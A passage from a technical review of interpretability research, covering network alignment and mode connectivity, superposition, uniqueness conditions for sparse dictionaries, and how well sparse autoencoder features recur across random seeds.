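Learned matching optimises the same kind of loss that researchers use to judge it. This is less circular than it sounds, because every permitted change preserves the network's function exactly. Learning therefore can't improve either network and only selects which equivalent copy to average. Researchers also measure the barriers on test data, so memorised training examples can't explain them. The results establish that some copy of B has a nearly flat path to A.

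They do not establish that this copy pairs each part of B with its true counterpart in A. A rotation of 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, and learned matching tunes them to make the average perform well. Weight matching is a cleaner test because it does not use the loss. It removed 79 per cent of the barrier on CIFAR-10 and 64 per cent for the language models. The further reduction from learned matching is weaker evidence of a shared structure. Measuring how far learned matching lowers the barrier between networks known to work differently would help, but Theus and colleagues aligned only pairs trained on the same task.

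Aligning networks with *soft permutations*, which can match one neuron to a mixture of several, often improved the averaged network but generally changed the function of the network being aligned. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the two networks differ only by a symmetry.

Another approach removes the symmetries before training. Some of each neuron's weights are fixed at random values, in a different pattern for each neuron, so that the neurons are no longer interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which networks without permutation and scaling symmetries were more linearly connected. This approach doesn't require fitting an alignment to the loss, but the networks share their fixed weights, which push both training runs towards the same arrangement.

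Such interventions do not always work. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that neurons can remain interchangeable on the data even when they are not interchangeable in general. For instance, a neuron that cannot read one pixel may recover that pixel's value from correlated neighbouring pixels.

Because of this dependence on data, two networks with zero barrier between them can still use different mechanisms. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and the correct output is their shared value. Network A outputs x₁ and network B outputs x₂. Any network interpolated between them outputs λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂, which is correct on all the data, so the barrier is zero. But on the new input (1, 0), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. The networks use different information, and measuring loss on the original data cannot reveal this difference.

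Low barriers are also not transitive, as true equivalence must be. If A is a rearranged copy of B, and B is a rearranged copy of C, then A is a rearranged copy of C. But *Model Merging* describes three ImageNet networks for which two of the pairs merged well and the third merged poorly. The networks' different training schedules may explain this, but merging well still did not guarantee that two networks were rearranged copies of each other.

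To compare mechanisms more directly, McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained five tiny transformers to check strings of brackets, all with the same fixed input and output weights. After alignment, the networks' outputs were almost the same. McCann then replaced the output of one component at a time, such as an attention head, with its average and measured how much the loss rose. If the aligned networks worked the same way, the same components should matter in each. But the effects in the first network correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69. With ten components per network, these correlations are imprecise, and a better alignment might raise them, but they show how networks can behave very similarly while depending differently on their parts.

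### Moving a dictionary from one seed to another

McCann also tested whether a rotation can transfer an SAE from one network to another, using nine versions of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed. Pythia-70m is a public language model with 70 million parameters and 512 stream dimensions. McCann recorded two models' activations on the same text, found the orthogonal matrix that best mapped one set to the other, and applied the first model's SAE to the second model's activations.

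Without the rotation, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 at different points in the network. A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation. With the rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The fitted matrices resembled random rotations. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with a predicted 32.00, and their angles were spread as evenly as expected. Neither test rules out a reordering of coordinates, but McCann also compared each matrix with the closest permutation, which was only about 7 per cent closer than the identity, as expected for a random rotation. The special coordinates that Adam produces therefore do not give the models a shared set of axes, perhaps because only a small minority of coordinates are special.

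McCann concludes that feature dictionaries are universal up to a rotation. This result is preliminary, partly because the explained variance recovered after rotation is a weak test of a dictionary. In the bracket models, the SAE reconstructed featureless random noise, matched to the mean and covariance of real activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Rotated activations from another seed scored hardly better, at 0.976 to 0.990. A rotation that only aligned the directions of greatest variation could therefore produce much of the recovery.

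A result from McCann is also difficult to reconcile with random rotations between models. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared their dictionaries without rotating them. At intermediate layers, the average cosine similarity between a direction and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' activations differed by a random rotation, their feature directions would too, and the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann suggests that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes, but each decoder also has to reconstruct activations in its own model's axes.

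A simpler explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random directions and changed little during training. The paper does not report whether they shared an initialisation, but it does report using only 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate the Pythia SAEs, or 16 tokens per latent. Even SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds tend to agree less than this. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a score of 0.82 for ReLU SAEs on a larger Pythia model, though on a somewhat different measure. Repeating McCann's comparison with independent starting directions would show whether shared initialisation explains the agreement.

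The activity of individual latents better indicates how much the rotation transfers. McCann ran the first model's SAE on both models and correlated each latent's activations across the same tokens. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 ranged from 15 per cent at the worst point in the network to about half at the best. The rotation recovers some of the correspondence between the models, but a latent labelled "responds to French text" in the first model may not fit that label in the second.

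## Superposition and the conditions for a unique decomposition

Aligning two networks removes differences in neuron order and choice of axes, but it doesn't determine how to divide either network's activations into features. If a layer's features lay along known, linearly independent directions, simple algebra would give the strength of each feature. In superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be independent and the strengths may not be unique. In practice, researchers don't know the directions either.

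### Why networks store more features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then restore the list. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network multiplied the list f by a matrix W to get a short vector h, and rebuilt the list as

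f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column w of W is the direction that stores one feature. The loss was the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features were present. When they were always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

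Two terms in the loss pull against each other. For a network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ·(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ·(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is *interference*: a reading along one direction also picks up part of every active feature that is not at right angles to it. Without a ReLU, interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains, so the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. A ReLU makes some interference free. If only one feature is active and its direction has a negative dot product with another, the second feature's reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias removes small positive readings too.

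A network can store two equally important features in one dimension as +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Either feature can be recovered exactly when it appears alone, but if both have strength 1, then h = 0 and both are lost. If each feature is present with probability p and the biases are zero, the expected squared error is p²/3. If the network instead gives the dimension to one feature and always guesses the average for the other, the error is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is far better at p = 0.1, where its error is 0.003 compared with 0.031, but worse at p = 1, where its error is 0.333 compared with 0.083. The errors are equal at p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between such strategies as sparsity and importance change.

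The number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold more features. But stored features are useful only if they can be read back. Shi and colleagues point out that in the two-feature case, every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

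### Many codes for one activation

Let the feature directions be the columns of an n × K matrix D, with K > n. An activation is then x = Df, where f is its code. Because D has more columns than rows, there are nonzero vectors z with Dz = 0, and adding any of them to f leaves x unchanged. The solutions of Dz = 0 form a space of at least K − n dimensions. For an SAE with 4,096 latents and 768-dimensional activations, the code for every activation has at least 3,328 dimensions of freedom.

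The smallest interesting case has three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

They add up to zero, so adding the same number c to all three strengths changes nothing. The activation x = (1, 0) therefore has the code (1 + c, c, c) for every c:

| Code | c | Nonzero entries | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
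| (0, −1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

If we allow only one nonzero entry, (1, 0, 0) is the only possible code. It also has the smallest sum of absolute values, which an L1 penalty favours. If we allow two nonzero entries, (0, −1, −1) also qualifies, but we can exclude it by requiring non-negative strengths. Non-negativity alone is not enough, since (2, 1, 1) also passes. Requiring non-negative strengths with at most two active gives exactly one code for every point in the plane, because the three directions cut the plane into three wedges and each point is a combination of the two directions bordering its wedge.

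A rule that picks one code may pick the wrong one. Suppose the network's features had strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). Subtracting 0.3 from each gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), which is the non-negative code with at most two active entries. If we allow negative strengths and minimise the sum of absolute values, we get (0.2, 0, −0.2) instead. All three codes produce the same activation. Choosing a sparse code recovers the original strengths only if they were sparse enough.

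### The spark condition

The triangle is ambiguous with two active features because its three directions are linearly dependent. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, state the general requirement, which they call the *spark condition*. It applies to codes with at most k nonzero entries:

if Df = Df′, then f = f′

The difference f − f′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition means that every set of 2k columns is linearly independent. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) writes this as spark(D) > 2k, where the *spark* is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns. The triangle has a spark of 3, so it meets the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Its non-negative codes are still unique for k = 2. The condition is therefore stricter than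 necessary for SAEs whose latents cannot be negative.

Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so k can be at most n/2. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix with n ≥ 2k satisfies the condition. A trained dictionary is not a random matrix, however, so this result doesn't guarantee that it satisfies the condition. Checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Even a dictionary that satisfies the condition can contain two directions one degree apart, and a tiny reconstruction error is then enough to exchange one for the other.

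### When the dictionary is unknown

SAE training has to find D and f together. Without sparsity this is hopeless. For any invertible K × K matrix M,

x = D·f = (D·M⁻¹)·(M·f)

so the mixed dictionary D·M⁻¹ with the mixed codes M·f fits every activation exactly as well.

Sparsity excludes most mixtures, because mixing usually replaces zeros with nonzero entries, as rotating (2, 0) by 45 degrees did. Hillar and Sommer prove for square matrices that if k is smaller than the number of features, the only invertible mixtures that keep every k-sparse code k-sparse are reorderings and rescalings.

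Their main theorem covers dictionaries with more columns than rows. Let C(K, k) be the number of ways to choose k features out of K. For any K and k, there is a set of k·C(K, k)² sparse codes with the following property. Suppose a dictionary D satisfies the spark condition and produces activations from these codes. Then any other dictionary of K columns that reproduces the activations with k-sparse codes must have the same columns and codes as D, apart from their order and scale.

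The proof shows where the number comes from:

1. There are C(K, k) possible sets of active features. Take k·C(K, k) activations from each set, with strengths varied enough that any k of the activations are linearly independent.
2. The rival dictionary also has only C(K, k) possible active sets. For each original set, at least k of its activations must therefore share a single set in the rival dictionary.
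3. Those k activations span the whole space of the original set, so the two sets span the same space.
4. Once all these spaces match, so do the individual directions. Roughly speaking, two sets that share just one feature have spaces that meet in a line, and that line is the feature's direction.

For 16 features with three active at a time, C(16, 3) = 560, and the theorem uses 3 × 560² = 940,800 activations, which is sufficient but not necessary. If D is fixed in advance and the strengths are random, Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 activations from each active set are enough, or 2,240 in total. Garfinkle and Hillar's bound, K(k − 1)·C(K, k) + K, gives 17,936. Their result also covers small amounts of noise, with the error in the recovered dictionary growing in proportion to the noise.

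Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated 50,000 activations in eight dimensions from 16 random directions, three active at a time. A TopK SAE with the correct size and sparsity recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. A ReLU SAE reached only 0.63 on the same data, so a training method can miss a unique solution even when one exists.

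The theorem also assumes that the alternative dictionary has the right number of columns. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, it still matched the true directions at 0.95, but two training runs matched each other at only 0.77. With extra latents, several could match the same feature, and different runs learned different ones.

None of these sample sizes is attainable for a language model. With 4,096 latents and 40 active, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible active sets, and the main theorem requires more than 10¹⁹⁴ activations. Even the version with random strengths requires about 10⁹⁸. A real model presumably uses a tiny fraction of these sets, so a more useful theorem would place conditions only on the sets that occur.

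Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in five dimensions. The dictionary contains the five axes e₁ to e₅ and a sixth direction v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The six features form a ring, and only neighbours in the ring are active together. The dictionary fails the spark condition for k = 2 because v − e₅ = e₁ + e₃. Enough data still determine all six directions, but the activation v − e₅ has two equally sparse codes, one using v and e₅ and the other using e₁ and e₃.

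### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) is mainly about this gap between dictionaries and codes. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. This definition doesn't require knowing the model's true features, so researchers can test it on real activations.

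Their Theorem 3.2 states that a fixed dictionary is not enough. They construct a dictionary for which every encoder has a rival that reconstructs the activations within the same error and obeys the same sparsity limit, but uses different latents on some inputs. A small version has four unit directions in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5

The activation (1, 1) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 0.745·d₃ + 0.745·d₄. Both codes are exact, non-negative and have two active latents.

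The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, which is weaker than the paper's claim to show theoretically that SAEs are highly unstable. In the construction, every direction lies in a space of only k dimensions, so the dictionary could not reconstruct the varied activations of a language model. The rival encoder can also be any continuous function, whereas an ordinary SAE encoder is a linear map followed by a simple selection step. Still, the theorem shows that we cannot infer stable codes from a stable dictionary without further evidence.

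The remedy in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is the *restricted isometry property*. It requires that for every code z with a limited number of nonzero entries,

(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖²

for some δ below 1. If this holds for the difference between two codes, codes that differ a lot must produce activations that differ a lot. The property is therefore a version of the spark condition that copes with small errors. For two directions with cosine similarity c, the smallest possible δ is |c|. The four directions above fail completely, because the difference between the two codes for (1, 1) is a nonzero list that D maps to zero.

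Checking every combination of latents is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues check only those that occur in the data. They combine the active latents of any two observed inputs and require the inequality to hold for all codes that use the combined set. This is the *approximate* restricted isometry property.

Theorem 3.6 then restores near-uniqueness, provided the data are varied enough. If two SAEs have this property and reconstruct every input with a small enough error, their dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, within margins that shrink to zero as the error does. The theorem requires every latent to belong to two observed active sets that share no other latent, and the strengths within each active set to vary in all directions. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. It first matches the spaces that active sets span and then finds individual latents where two spaces meet.

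After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proofs into the proof checker Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that the original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. The proof requires a varied group of inputs that share an active set in both SAEs, but the assumption guaranteed such a group for only one SAE. They fixed the proof with a stronger assumption.

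For unit-length activations and k = 40, the formal theorem allows a reconstruction error of at most about 0.7 per cent of an activation's length, and usually much less. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to about 41 per cent of the length. The theorem therefore does not apply to their trained SAEs, though it suggests which properties to improve.

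### Measuring and improving code stability

To measure stability, Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm and recorded the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They used the same pairs to compare the codes on two measures. The *active-set overlap* is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. The *code error* is the distance between the two codes divided by their average length.

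They tested four designs. The first was an ordinary TopK SAE. The second, AbsTopK, keeps the k values largest in magnitude, including negative ones, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The third, iSAE ("identifiable SAE"), adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the isometry property. The fourth, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

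Each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time. The language-model activations came from Pythia-160M, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-70m, and the image activations came from the vision model DINOv2. Both kinds have 768 dimensions.

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary cosine | Active-set overlap | Code error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
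| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

For the TopK SAEs on Pythia, dictionaries from different seeds agreed at a cosine of 0.813, but their active sets overlapped by only 0.398. With 40 active latents in each code, only about 23 coincide. A new seed would therefore change almost half the features in a description such as "these 40 features are present in this sentence".

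The dictionaries also differed, so this gap does not isolate the effect in Theorem 3.2. A cosine of 0.813 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and latents that far apart would respond to partly different inputs even if every code were unique. Training several encoders for one frozen dictionary would separate the two causes.

On Pythia, allowing negative values produced the largest gain. The isometry penalty reduced the measured deviation it targets from 0.183 to 0.114, but the active-set overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoders and computed new codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method that adds one direction at a time, the penalty raised the overlap between these codes from 0.398 to 0.472. On DINOv2, the penalty also raised the overlap of the SAEs' own codes.

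The multistep encoder reconstructed both kinds of activation best but had the lowest active-set overlap and dictionary cosine on both. More accurate reconstruction therefore did not bring the dictionaries or active sets closer together, although according to the theorem it eventually must. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main obstacle and add that the SAEs may be too small.

The same changes worked almost perfectly on synthetic data. With 4,096 random true directions, the active-set overlap rose from 0.113 for TopK to 0.487 for AbsTopK and 0.997 for iSAE-ME. Part of the increase from TopK to AbsTopK was built into the test, because the true strengths could be negative and a TopK SAE cannot represent them when they are. When the true directions came in clusters, which makes them harder to tell apart, the overlap for iSAE-ME was 0.873.

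Stability also did not make the SAEs clearly more useful. On a standard set of tests for Pythia SAEs, all four designs detected known concepts with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. On a test of how well they remove misleading correlations from a classifier, TopK scored 0.381, iSAE 0.348 and iSAE-ME 0.293. Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favour TopK because the test switches latents off by setting them to zero, which has a clearer meaning when latents cannot be negative. iSAE-ME disturbed the language model's predictions least.

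### Imperfect reconstruction and features that occur together

Garfinkle and Hillar give an example of what goes wrong when the permitted error is too large. Suppose two features lie at right angles and never occur together. A single direction halfway between them can represent both if we accept an error of about 0.71 for features of strength 1. The code is still sparse, but one latent now covers two features. Real SAEs have a smaller average error than this, but a rare feature contributes little to that average, so an SAE can still represent it badly.

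Even perfect reconstruction does not identify features that always occur together. If two features always have equal strengths, the activations contain only multiples of d₁ + d₂. One latent along that sum reconstructs them with one active entry instead of two, so sparsity favours merging the features. If their strengths vary independently and can be negative, the activations fill a plane, and any two independent directions in that plane describe them equally well. Nelson and colleagues exclude both cases by assuming that no two latents always occur together.

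Nested features also break the conditions, because another dictionary can represent the same activations more sparsely. Suppose that "dog" is active only when "animal" is, while "animal" also occurs alone. If "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), a text about dogs has the activation (1, 1) and a text about cats has (1, 0). The original dictionary needs two active latents for the dog text. A second dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 needs only one, and its L1 penalty for that text is 1.41 instead of 2. However, its "animal" latent is inactive on the dog text, a pattern known as feature absorption.

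This example also violates the assumptions of Theorem 3.6. Any two active sets that contain "dog" also share "animal", so no pair has only "dog" in common. Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not apply either, because it requires examples of every combination, including dogs that are not animals.

Nested features tend to be correlated, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from tests on handwritten digits that ordinary SAEs have trouble with correlated features. These SAEs compute all their latents in one step, which works best when the directions are nearly orthogonal. The paper proposes an SAE that selects one direction, subtracts its contribution and then selects the next from what remains.

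### Weak encoders

An exact sparse-coding method solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, while an SAE encoder learns one function that produces the code directly. The encoder is much faster but can miss the best code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the established term *amortisation gap* for the resulting loss.

The triangle shows why the gap can be unavoidable. Consider these three activations, each with its unique non-negative code of at most two entries:

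| Activation | Code |
|---|---|
| d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87) | (1, 1, 0) |
| d₁ + d₃ = (0.5, −0.87) | (1, 0, 1) |
| halfway between them: (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |

The first latent should equal 1 at the first two points and 0.5 halfway between them. Its input in a ReLU or TopK SAE is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. If that function equals 1 at both points, it also equals 1 halfway between them. The selection step can only keep this value or replace it with 0, so it cannot produce 0.5. No choice of encoder weights therefore gives all three codes, even though the dictionary is perfect and the codes are unique. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that such encoders have a nonzero amortisation gap even where exact sparse coding would succeed.

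This limits how far Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to SAEs. Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs under a *round-trip* condition, which requires that encoding Df return f for every k-sparse code f. This condition implies the spark condition, because if two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both. But an encoder that is linear up to its selection step may not be able to meet the round-trip condition.

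A weak encoder may also harm the dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared SAEs with FISTA, which improves each input's code over many steps. On synthetic data with enough dimensions, FISTA recovered the true codes almost perfectly, while SAEs scored between 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. FISTA still scored lower with the SAE's dictionary than with a dictionary learned using FISTA, so the SAE's directions were also poor, perhaps because they had been fitted to poor codes.

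### The limits of SAEs in theory

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE that minimises reconstruction error recovers the original features. They study a simplified SAE with no biases or L1 penalty, in which the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder. They assume that the model stores its features as opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models, and derive a solution in which the SAE's dictionary is exactly the set of the model's feature directions.

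Even then, the strengths can be wrong. With the triangle and the strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), for two reasons. First, the strengths (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation, so no decoder could recover the original strengths from the activation alone. Second, the encoder doesn't return (0.4, 0.2, 0) either, and the reconstruction misses a quarter of the activation's squared length.

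In another example, the first feature has its own dimension and the other two share one as opposite directions. The strengths (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) become (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature was the strongest but now looks weaker than the first, even though the reconstruction is perfect. Cui and colleagues describe this as a failure of SAEs, but the network's later layers receive the same activation and cannot recover the lost strengths from it either. If "feature" means something the network can still use at that point, (0.5, 0.2, 0) is arguably the better description.

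The proposed solution is not always the best for polygons. For the triangle, the SAE with the true directions rebuilds only half of d₁ + d₂. Four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) would rebuild every activation in the plane exactly, with at most two active. This counterexample undermines the closed-form theorem as stated, since the theorem allows more latents than features. But it strengthens the paper's broader conclusion, because the dictionary with the lower error contains only one of the three true directions.

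Cui and colleagues also prove that the true feature directions become an optimal solution as the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1, provided no two directions have a positive dot product. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique up to the order of the latents. In this limit, an activation almost never contains a mixture of features that the SAE would have to separate. Consistent with this, in their synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became rarer.

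For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving more weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that seem to mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M, the stronger of two weightings raised an automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average across the model's 12 layers. The score measures how well one language model can predict a latent's activity from a description written by another. A latent can score well without matching a latent from a second training run, and Cui and colleagues did not test whether their weighting makes dictionaries agree.

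## Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

The uniqueness theorems require more data and more accurate reconstruction than SAEs for language models have, so we can't use them to predict whether two real dictionaries will agree. Researchers test this by training several SAEs on the same model's activations with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose also kept the data in the same order.

### Pairing the latents

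Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, comparing two dictionaries starts with computing the cosine similarity between every latent in dictionary A and every latent in dictionary B. *Nearest-neighbour matching* pairs each latent in A with its most similar latent in B, so several latents in A may be matched to the same latent in B. *One-to-one matching* uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

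Suppose each dictionary has three latents:

A: a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1)

B: b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0, 1, 0), b₃ = (0, 0, 1)

| | Nearest neighbour, from A | Nearest neighbour, from B | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | 1, 0.96, 1 | 1, 0.28, 1 | 1, 0.28, 1 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Latents with a match of at least 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

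Nearest-neighbour matching from A to B makes the dictionaries look almost identical, because a₁ and a₂ both match b₁ and the missing counterpart for b₂ goes unnoticed. One-to-one matching shows that b₂ has no counterpart, but it pairs a₂ with b₂, so a₂ looks new even though it is only 16 degrees from b₁.

One-to-one matching can also separate a well-matched pair. Suppose a₁ has cosines of 0.75 with b₁ and 0.65 with b₂, and a₂ has cosines of 0.65 with b₁ and 0.2 with b₂. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives the highest total, so neither pair reaches 0.7, although a₁ and b₁ would have.

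The choice of matching method matters little in large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents with both methods. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two methods matched.

### Thresholds and averages

Many studies count a latent as recurring if its match has a cosine of at least 0.7, a loose threshold that allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Suppose dictionary A has perpendicular latents for "cat" and "dog", and dictionary B has one latent halfway between them. That latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so nearest-neighbour matching counts both of A's latents as present in B, even though B's single latent does not distinguish cats from dogs.

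Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test. They match latents once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of latents that pass this test, the share that pass the looser one, and the average nearest-neighbour cosine.

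Song and colleagues use an average without a threshold, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of n unit-length latents, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|

where the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings π. Because of the absolute value, two opposite directions count as a perfect match. For a latent that can be negative, this is reasonable. The latents of ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs cannot be negative, so opposite directions may represent different features.

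The average cosine of matched pairs and the share of pairs above the threshold can also rank the same dictionaries in opposite orders. If every matched pair has a cosine of 0.69, the average is 0.69 and the share is zero. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.2, the average is 0.60 but the share is 50 per cent.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The average matched cosine was 0.454, but only 2.2 per cent of latents were shared under the strict test. Latents with a middling cosine can have different meanings. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

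High cosines are more informative. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the automatic descriptions of matched latents were. The average was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for those with the lowest cosines. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of whether matched latents respond to the same tokens. For latents that recurred in every run, the median correlation was 0.90 with the best match and at most 0.03 with the second-best.

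### Agreement by chance

Two unrelated dictionaries contain some similar directions by chance. The cosines between random unit vectors in d dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the largest of n such cosines is typically a little below √(2·ln n / d). With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match has a cosine of about 0.14, so an average best-match cosine of 0.14 between two dictionaries would mean no agreement beyond chance.

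This baseline depends on the number of dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The average nearest-neighbour cosine between seeds levelled off at 0.73, only 2.44 times the random baseline of about 0.30. On one layer of the larger model Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline. The share of features whose best match has a cosine above 0.7 needs less correction for chance in high dimensions. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, no match reached that threshold.

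Dictionaries can reconstruct well without agreeing with each other. In the arithmetic model, reconstruction error stopped falling by epoch 20, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found the same delay. With limited training, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 per cent of the random baseline. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement in the latents' activity and effects lagged behind. The study therefore recommends reporting these measures together, each with a suitable baseline.

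It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as statistically dependent. Nine SAEs give 36 pairs, and each SAE appears in eight of them, so one unusual run affects many of the scores.

High agreement can also be temporary. Liu found that resetting inactive latents during training raised the average cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level reached without resetting.

Standard quality tests do not detect the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. It reports that these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. One version never trains its decoder, so two such SAEs with different seeds would have unrelated dictionaries. A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence that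 a dictionary would recur with a different seed.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. SAEs trained from two different seeds shared only 42 per cent of their latents under the strict test. The share was 30 per cent for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The matched pairs fell into two groups by cosine similarity, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated latents, so the low share was not simply due to many pairs falling just below 0.7.

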